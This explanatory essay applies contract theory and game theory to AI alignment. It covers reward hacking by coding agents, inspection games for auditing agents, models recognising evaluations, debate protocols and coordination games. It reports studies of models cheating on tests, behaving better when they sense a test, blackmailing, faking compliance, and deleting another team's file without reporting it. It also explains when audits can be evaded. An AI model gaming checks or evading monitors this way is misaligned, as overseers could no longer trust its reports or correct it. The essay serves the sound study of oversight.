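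Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If the unmeasured part of the job is essential and the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure the builder's attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from it. Commercial builders work to standards that the buyer can specify and monitor, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

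The result assumes that the agent does some work without a bonus and finds an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on the other. If teaching the tested skills made the rest easier to teach, a bonus would do less harm and might help. The principal can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. Or she can forbid distractions instead of rewarding effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that she should restrict the agent's other activities most tightly when the work she wants is hardest to measure.

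### Reward hacking

In one reported case, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. This could raise her rating without her doing the teaching it was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes as exploiting loopholes in how designers specified a reward.

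Developers often train coding agents on real software projects with a known bug, and reward a fix if it passes a set of tests. The tests are easy to run, but they can't show whether the agent worked out the fix or found it somewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave leading models unfamiliar problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files where the version-control system stores that history, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

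Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of one model's training, makes this plausible. One environment exposed the official fix in the project's history, another left reference solutions on the agent's machine, and a third revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The developers had audited their environments before training, yet they merged 305 fixes across 114 of them during the run.

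Some models cheat far more often than others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes results from 25 scenarios that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. This gap suggests that developers can train most reward hacking out of a model, or at least most of the kinds that tests cover.

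### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers can close the loopholes they find but can never close them all. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too expensive to spell out, and care about things that no court could verify. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, except that the third obstacle is a learning problem engineers don't know how to solve, rather than a court's inability to verify something. Badly specified rewards are therefore routine, and designers should plan for them.

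Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker whose contract also covers only the boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add terms to her contract. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because breaking the vase could be justified if the boxes contained medical equipment that someone urgently needed.

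Language models can fail to act on norms they have learned, though they should do better than the robot because their training text contains a great deal about what people expect of one another. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

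Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the comparison with contracts holds even though an employee arrives with her own interests and needs a reason to serve her employer's, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. If the designer gets the reward wrong, the system's goal differs from what the designer wants. The system can then do well by its reward at the designer's expense, so they are playing a game even if the system never plans to deceive anyone. The problem with the teacher's bonus can therefore arise in engineering too. A self-driving car's reward can easily include speed but not consideration for other drivers, so its designers may do better to reward speed less than they could.

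### The inspection game

Instead of relying on the reward alone, the principal can check how the agent did the work. Suppose cheating gains the agent 2 if nobody checks and costs it 8 if the principal catches it. A check costs the principal 1 and always reveals cheating in time to prevent the damage. Undetected cheating costs her 20. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Principal checks | Principal doesn't check |
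|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent cheats** | −8, −1 | 2, −20 |

No cell in the payoff table is an equilibrium. If the agent is honest, the principal would rather not spend resources on checking. If she doesn't check, the agent would rather cheat. If the agent cheats, she would rather check, and if she checks, the agent would rather be honest. In equilibrium both therefore randomise, as in matching pennies.

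If the principal checks with probability c, the agent expects 2(1 − c) − 8c, or 2 − 10c, from cheating. This is 0 when c is 0.2, so checking at least 20% of the time is enough to deter cheating. If the agent cheats with probability s, the principal expects to lose 20s by not checking and 1 by checking. These losses are equal when s is 0.05. In equilibrium, therefore, the principal checks 20% of the time and the agent cheats 5% of the time.

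Suppose she raises the penalty from 8 to 18. The agent now expects 2 − 20c from cheating, so the equilibrium rate of checking falls to 10%. The rate of cheating stays at 5%, because it depends only on the principal's own costs. If the agent cheated less often, checking wouldn't be worthwhile, but if she stopped checking, the agent would cheat more. The heavier penalty leaves her no better off, because her savings on checks are offset by the cheating she misses, which rises from 4% to 4.5% of all jobs.

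*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) drew this conclusion about criminals and the police, and recommended changing the police's payoffs instead. In the example, a tool that halves the cost of a check also halves the rate of cheating, to 2.5%.

The result changes if the principal can announce a checking rate and stick to it. If she commits to checking 21% of jobs at random, the agent expects −0.1 from cheating, so it is honest every time, and she loses an average of 0.21 per job instead of 1. Heavier penalties now help because they let her check less often. With a penalty of 18, checking 11% of jobs is enough to deter cheating. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits the idea of committing to a checking rate to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966.

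But once the agent is always honest, every check looks like a waste of money, and a principal who is free to skip checks will be tempted to. She has to commit to checking, perhaps by letting a program she can't override choose which jobs to check. Von Stengel also studies a game in which an inspector has a limited number of checks and the other player can watch the inspector. That player obeys the rules while any checks remain and breaks the rules at every opportunity after the last one. A company that audits an AI agent should therefore not let it find out that the month's audit budget is gone.

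People don't quite play the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play a version for money over 30 rounds. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5, and the penalty was 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%, but it reduced both, theft more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as far as the theory assumes. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, instead questions the game's payoffs, and finds that the severity of punishment can matter when the payoffs are informed by empirical studies.

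*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) offers some evidence about language models too. Agents presented their reasoning as a set of claims that an auditor could spot-check, and stricter punishment reduced the rate of failed audits to 17%. Checking a few claims at random worked about as well as checking them all. The effect of punishment doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the budget of checks was fixed, so the auditor couldn't check less often when the agents behaved well.

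### Choosing the rules

Announcing a checking rate is a simple example of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. For another example, suppose a developer asks three users how cautious an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 5 and 8. If the developer takes the average, about 5.3, the third user can raise it to 6 by answering 10. If the developer takes the middle answer, 5, the third user can't gain by lying, because any answer above 5 leaves the result unchanged and any answer below 5 moves it further from the 8 he wants. The other two can't gain by lying either. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys more elaborate rules for the same problem, which arises when people with conflicting preferences give the feedback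 that trains a model.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies mechanism design to an inspection game between two language models. The solver writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor accepts the program or writes a test meant to expose a bug in it. Both models learn from rewards. In equilibrium, as in the table above, how often the solver behaves well depends on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends on the solver's rewards.

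They also point out that training may never settle at this equilibrium. As the solver becomes more reliable, the auditor gets less reward from checking and learns to check less, so the solver can become less reliable again. They therefore keep changing the rewards. A controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while, and scores the results on problems not used in training. It then chooses again, favouring sets that have done well but still trying those it is unsure about. The score reflects what the principal cares about, which differs from what the models are rewarded for. A correct program that the auditor accepts counts as 1, a bug that it catches as 0.5, declining to answer as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed bug as −1.

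Agarwal and colleagues tried this on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for 80 rounds. The share of problems for which the solver gave a wrong program, which they call its hallucination rate, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor, the rate ended at about 60%. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correct answers.

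Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the new solver solved fewer problems overall than the one with the simple reward, although it was right more often when it did answer. Rewarding a model for declining can easily make it decline too often. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it 0.1 for declining, it ended up declining 97.5% of the time. They ran each main version only once, so some of the difference may be luck. The controller finished with nearly equal estimates for all eight sets of rewards, which fits their view that changing the rewards matters more than finding the best set.

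Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour after deployment, so *Institutional AI* proposes building incentives into the system where agents work. Its "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions lower an agent's payoff, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and rewards and sanctions are meant to make compliance each agent's best response. The proposal is mostly theoretical, and the inspection game suggests where it might fail. If some monitors are also AI agents, their own incentives will affect how much the monitored agents cheat, so a designer who concentrates on sanctions may be adjusting the wrong payoffs.

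### Deterring an agent and training one

A penalty can deter only an agent that values what it would lose. Training doesn't work by deterrence, so the model doesn't have to foresee a penalty or care about it. When Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something, they mean only that training makes the behaviour more likely.

Suppose cheating earns a reward of 2 if it goes undetected and −8 if it is caught, while honesty earns 0. If developers check one training run in five, cheating earns an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, the same as honesty, so training favours neither. If they check more often, training makes cheating rarer. But some kinds of cheating are harder to catch than others. If the checks catch a crude trick half the time and a subtle one only 5% of the time, the crude trick earns an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, and the subtle one earns 0.95 × 2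 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5. Training then discourages the crude trick but unintentionally encourages the subtle one.

Training also has effects that outlast the reward. A contractor who is honest only because of the checks will cheat when they stop. A trained agent may stay honest out of something like habit, or it may have learned to be honest only when it detects a check, and we can't tell which from its record under checks. Bad habits can also last. Gui's models kept searching for answers that weren't there, which looks more like a habit than a best response. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the models couldn't be sure that the answer was missing, and they searched most on the problems where finding it would have helped most. *Avalon-M1* cites a more worrying result from 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to commit sabotage and fake compliance with their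 training. Unlike a contractor, whose character stays the same after getting away with a shortcut, a model rewarded for one may change how it behaves elsewhere.

Sanctions like those in *Institutional AI* have to influence an agent already at work, whose choices training has already shaped. The audited agents in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* did respond to punishment, but the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't write better essays for causes they had said they preferred. An operator therefore can't assume that a promised reward or a threatened loss will matter to an agent. Some sanctions, such as removing an agent's permission to delete files, limit what the agent can do whether or not it minds the loss.

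## When can you believe what an agent says or how it behaves in a test?

Rewards and checks deal with hidden action, where the principal can't see what the agent does. She may not know what the agent wants, either. A company choosing an AI system can ask it about its goals and watch it in tests, but a system with a harmful goal has a reason to answer and behave as a safe one would. How much the company can learn depends on what each kind of system would gain by misleading the company.

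### Players with private information

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse a game whose players don't know one another's payoffs. He called the possible versions of a player its types. Each player's type is drawn at random at the start, with probabilities that everyone knows, and only that player learns it. A strategy has to specify what each of the player's types would do, because the other players must respond without knowing which type they face.

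Suppose one system in ten has a harmful goal. For the company, deploying a safe system is worth 10, deploying a harmful one is worth −100, and doing without is worth 0. If the company can't tell which type a system is, deploying it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the company should do without. If it could tell, it would deploy only the safe systems and average 9. The result is sensitive to the starting probability, which for AI systems is largely a guess. If 9% of systems were harmful, deploying would be slightly better than doing without.

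### When free messages carry information

The easiest way to learn a system's type is to ask it. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, it doesn't bind the sender, and it can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982.

An AI assistant knows which of two insurance policies, A or B, is better for a customer. She thinks each is equally likely to be better, and her payoff is 1 if she picks the better one and 0 if she doesn't. If the assistant gets the same payoff as she does, it can name the better policy and she can buy it. Neither would gain by doing anything else, so she can believe the assistant even if there is no penalty for lying.

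Now suppose the assistant gets a payoff of 1 only when she picks the worse policy, which makes the game a form of matching pennies. Let t be the probability that it names the better policy. If t is above 0.5, she follows the advice, so the assistant would do better by always lying. If t is below 0.5, she does the opposite of what it says, so it would do better by telling the truth. Only t = 0.5 is stable, and then she learns nothing from the advice.

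Agreement doesn't guarantee communication, though. If the customer ignores everything the assistant says, the assistant has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if its words are random, she is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

Crawford and Sobel mainly studied players whose interests partly agree. Suppose an agent tells its user what budget a job needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The user wants to give exactly that amount, and the agent wants 10 more. If the user believed whatever figure the agent reported, the agent would add 10. If she then subtracted 10, it would add 20, and so on.

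A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the agent says "small" if the job needs less than 30 and "large" otherwise, and the user sets the budget at the middle of that range, 15 or 65. When the job needs exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is equally far from both budgets. It prefers 15 when the job needs less than 30 and 65 when the job needs more, so it never gains by lying. When the agent wants 10 more than the job needs, as it does here, no equilibrium has more than two messages that lead to different budgets. If it wanted 25 more, nothing it said would be informative.

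A system's assurance that it has no harmful goal is cheap talk from which the company can learn little. Systems with and without a harmful goal both want the company to deploy them, so both would give the assurance. A language model may not choose its words strategically at all, but then the assurance is evidence of how developers trained it to talk, which may have little to do with how it acts.

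### Signals that cost something

An action can carry information where words can't, if it is harder for one type of agent than for another. Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. A degree teaches nothing useful but takes effort, which is as bad as losing 0.5 in wages for an able worker and 1.5 for anyone else. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, an able worker nets 1.5 with a degree and 1 without, while a less able worker nets 0.5 with a degree and 1 without. Only able workers get degrees, so employers are right to believe that graduates are able and others aren't. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and their actions reveal which type they are.

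If the degree cost everyone 0.3, both types could get one. Employers would then learn nothing from it and, if half the workers were able, would pay every graduate 1.5. Each worker would net 1.2, more than the 1 that employers would pay someone without a degree. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike. A costly signal can therefore be uninformative, in this case because it costs both types the same.

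### A test as a signal

A test can separate safe systems from harmful ones because a harmful system may have to pass up an opportunity to pursue its goals in order to behave well, while a safe system gives up nothing.

If 100 of 1,000 systems are harmful, safe systems always pass the test and harmful ones pass 20% of the time, then 920 systems pass, and 20 of those are harmful. A pass therefore lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 2.2%, and deploying a system that has passed is worth about 7.6 to the company instead of −1. But if harmful systems can recognise a test and always pass, all 1,000 pass and the probability stays at 10%. The company should then deploy none of them, so the 900 safe systems also go unused because the harmful ones can imitate them.

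More tests help only if the results are independent. If each harmful system has a 20% chance of passing each time, a second pass cuts the probability that a system is harmful from 2.2% to about 0.4%. If instead one harmful system in five recognises every test and the rest recognise none, the same 20 systems pass however many tests the company runs, and the probability stays at 2.2%.

Whether a harmful system behaves well depends on how likely it thinks a test is. Suppose it gains 10 from doing harm in real use and loses 40 from doing harm in a test, because the company then withdraws it. If it thinks the probability of a test is q, its expected gain from doing harm is 10 − 50q, so it behaves well when q is above 0.2. If a quarter of its opportunities to do harm are tests and it can't tell which, it always behaves well. The tests then prevent harm, but they don't show the company that the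 system is harmful.

A test can be nearly useless even if the system recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose now that a cue appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real cases. When the cue is present, the probability that the system is being tested is 75%, so it behaves. Without the cue, that probability is under 4%, so it does harm. The system therefore passes 90% of its tests and does harm in 90% of real cases. A pass lowers the probability of harm only to 9.1%, which is exactly where the company breaks even.

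### Can models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work in *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

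Other measurements also show that models commonly recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied represented test prompts and real ones differently inside their networks. Chow writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests but didn't always express it in words, so reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to rule out such awareness.

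A model may recognise a test without acting on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that never considers the question unprompted may behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it varied independently.

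There are signs that some models act on their awareness of being tested. Anthropic scored the internal states of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, during automated audits. It found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures but objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one new model cheated much less when told it was in a test, while its predecessor hardly changed, but describes the result as very tentative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also blackmailed more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

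Li and colleagues add that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it treats the test as having no real consequences. A failure is then weaker evidence that the model is harmful. If safe systems fail 10% of the time for this reason and harmful ones fail 80% of the time, then 90 of the 900 safe systems and 80 of the 100 harmful ones fail, so a system that fails is slightly more likely to be safe than harmful.

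These results mean that passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks, but they don't show that models that pass are hiding something. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

### Three honest sources and a liar

AI agents also have to judge what others, including other agents, tell them. In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when a source is lying. In each episode, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict what an honest scout had said.

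When reports contradict each other, the contradiction can be strong evidence about which one is false. Suppose scout A says a route is fast, B and C say it is slow, and each report independently has a 5% chance of being false. The probability that only A is wrong is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The probability that B and C are both wrong and A is right is about 0.0024. A listener should therefore be 95% sure that A's report is false, and trust A less from then on.

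Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the ideal across four scenarios. But the liar was a script that didn't adapt. A strategic liar could tell the truth until a decision mattered enough to lie about, and language models have sent false signals in simulated nuclear crises.

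Making the models more suspicious wouldn't completely fix the problem, because they can also trust each other too little. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A lone informed agent looks much like a lone liar to the others, since both contradict the majority. People rely on institutions to tell them apart. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a single witness.

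### Debate

You may learn a lot from two advisers who oppose each other, even though a single adviser whose interests oppose yours tells you nothing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on this principle. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Only one agent can win, so the game is zero-sum and each has a reason to expose the other's lies.

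In one example, two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of argument until she reaches a claim that she can assess and that neither agent can overturn, so she doesn't need to know everything about either place.

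Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a question she couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice tells the judge that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks Alice how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count and asks again. After about 20 halvings they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice can reason backward from that last step and see that she will lose with any false total but can't lose with the true one.

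Irving and colleagues prove a general version. A judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP if a single agent supplies the proof. If two agents debate and both play perfectly, she can settle any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long they take), a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. They treat this result as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. They hope debate will work in practice because, they claim, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

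### Flaws that nobody can find

The claim can fail. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, and *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, their term for one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But she can't say which one is false without learning something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, but they built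 arguments about physics that were harder to tell from honest ones.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten of them finds nothing wrong 99% of the time. The primes debate avoided this problem only because Bob could work out which half was false. The PSPACE theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which a real debater lacks.

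Theorists have since changed the rules of debate to deal with this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the argument can stay mostly unwritten. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw in Alice's argument, so he no longer has to find it himself.

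However, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. Some true claims have no stable argument, and the protocol rejects them. The guarantee against dishonest arguments is also fairly weak, because it holds only on average over many questions and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem by redefining stability.

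*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. The new rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a few errors.

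The debate then continues on the paper he picked, which Alice has to support with further claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of five levels, he catches a lie in about one in 1,000 debates, so over 5,000 debates he would have a more than 99% chance of catching her at least once. Searching every branch, with 99 claims at each level, would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question, not only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can only ask for human judgements and has no information about how people make them.

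An honest debate may still influence the judge in unwanted ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with several different sets of true statements. If two accurate arguments support the same verdict and one also makes a particular company look good, a debater with a hidden interest in that company can choose that argument without hurting its chances of winning. In their model, slight biases that don't affect the verdict can add up over many rounds. They propose checking for biases that persist from round to round, which limits this strategy but makes more work for the judge.

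### Debate in experiments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, left accuracy at about 50%. The debates helped, but only modestly, since guessing between the two answers would also give 50%.

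AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The performance of AI judges matters because training a model takes far more verdicts than people can supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its tests on coding and logic problems, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

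Most of these experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using it at Google DeepMind to train a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as judge and no access to the right answers. Without a critic, the model kept getting higher scores from the judge, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell because it was learning to persuade the judge. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the right answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%.

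In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to look for faults regardless of its instructions. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Maths is also a favourable case for debate, because its answers are either right or wrong. On questions of judgement, where overseers would need debate most, a weak judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

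## What happens when agents with partly conflicting goals meet once?

Debate deliberately sets two agents against each other, so one wins only if the other loses. AI agents that meet in ordinary work usually have interests that partly agree, and they may never meet again. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind, but three others are just as important, partly because a remedy that works in one game can do harm in another.

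In the prisoner's dilemma between two agents on a shared line, each earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so trusting the other doesn't remove the incentive to defect. A fine of 1.5 for defecting removes it. Against a cooperator, an agent then earns 1.5 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, it earns −0.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so cooperation is now dominant.

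### Stag hunt

In a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two research agents could pool their computing time on one large experiment or each run a small one. The large experiment is worth 4 to each, and a small one is worth 3. An agent that sets its time aside for the large experiment gets nothing if the other doesn't join.

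| | B joins | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B joins with probability p, A expects 4p from joining and 3 from working alone, so joining is worthwhile only if p is at least three quarters. Both joining and both working alone are equilibria. An agent that has no idea what the other will do, and puts p at one half, expects only 2 from joining. Two such agents would both work alone, even though both prefer the large experiment.

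Each agent only needs assurance that the other will join, so fines are unnecessary and a simple message may be enough. With these payoffs, an agent that plans to work alone gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans.

### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Two warehouse robots that meet in a narrow aisle could have the same problem. If both swerve, each loses a little time and gets a payoff of 3. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −6.

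| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −6, −6 |

Each robot does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the two pure-strategy equilibria, one robot goes straight and the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B goes straight with probability q, A expects 3 − 2q from swerving and 4 − 10q from going straight. These are equal when q is 1/8, so each robot goes straight one time in eight, and they crash one time in 64. If crashes were worse, the robots would go straight less often. With a crash payoff of −14 instead of −6, each would go straight one time in 16, and they would crash one time in 256.

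Assurance is dangerous in this game because a robot that is sure the other will swerve does better by going straight. If both are sure, they crash. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as giving way to the robot heading north. If both follow the rule, they never crash, and neither gains by breaking it alone. But the robot that goes straight gets 4 and the one that swerves gets 1, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 2.75 each gets on average in the mixed equilibrium.

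A traffic controller can improve on both. Suppose it privately tells both robots to swerve seven times in nine, and otherwise tells one, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A robot told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so it obeys. A robot told to swerve knows there is a one-in-eight chance that the other is going straight, so it can't gain by disobeying. The robots never crash, and each averages about 2.89. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

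### Coordination and focal points

In a pure coordination game, the players only need to make the same choice. Suppose two search drones lose radio contact and have to meet at one of ten landmarks. All ten are equally good, so the payoffs don't help them choose. If both choose at random, they have a one in ten chance of meeting.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people do much better than this by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. The drones might both go to the place where someone last saw the missing person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. People often pick 1, 50 or 100. If half the players picked 1 and half picked 100, two strangers would match half the time, instead of one time in a hundred.

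A focal point works only if the same thing stands out to both players. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models in the main analysis did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The largest gaps seem to come from questions where the obvious answer depends on culture. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

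More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled, but picking the first option is no use if the partner's list is in a different order. Designers can avoid the problem by giving agents a convention, as traffic law does for drivers, but a convention can't cover every situation where two unfamiliar agents might meet.

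### A benchmark of 1,535 dilemmas

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle these games when the stakes sound real in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists more than 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties responding to each other and matched them with games. It then wrote a story for each match from both players' points of view, with payoffs between −10 and 10. In one story, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice.

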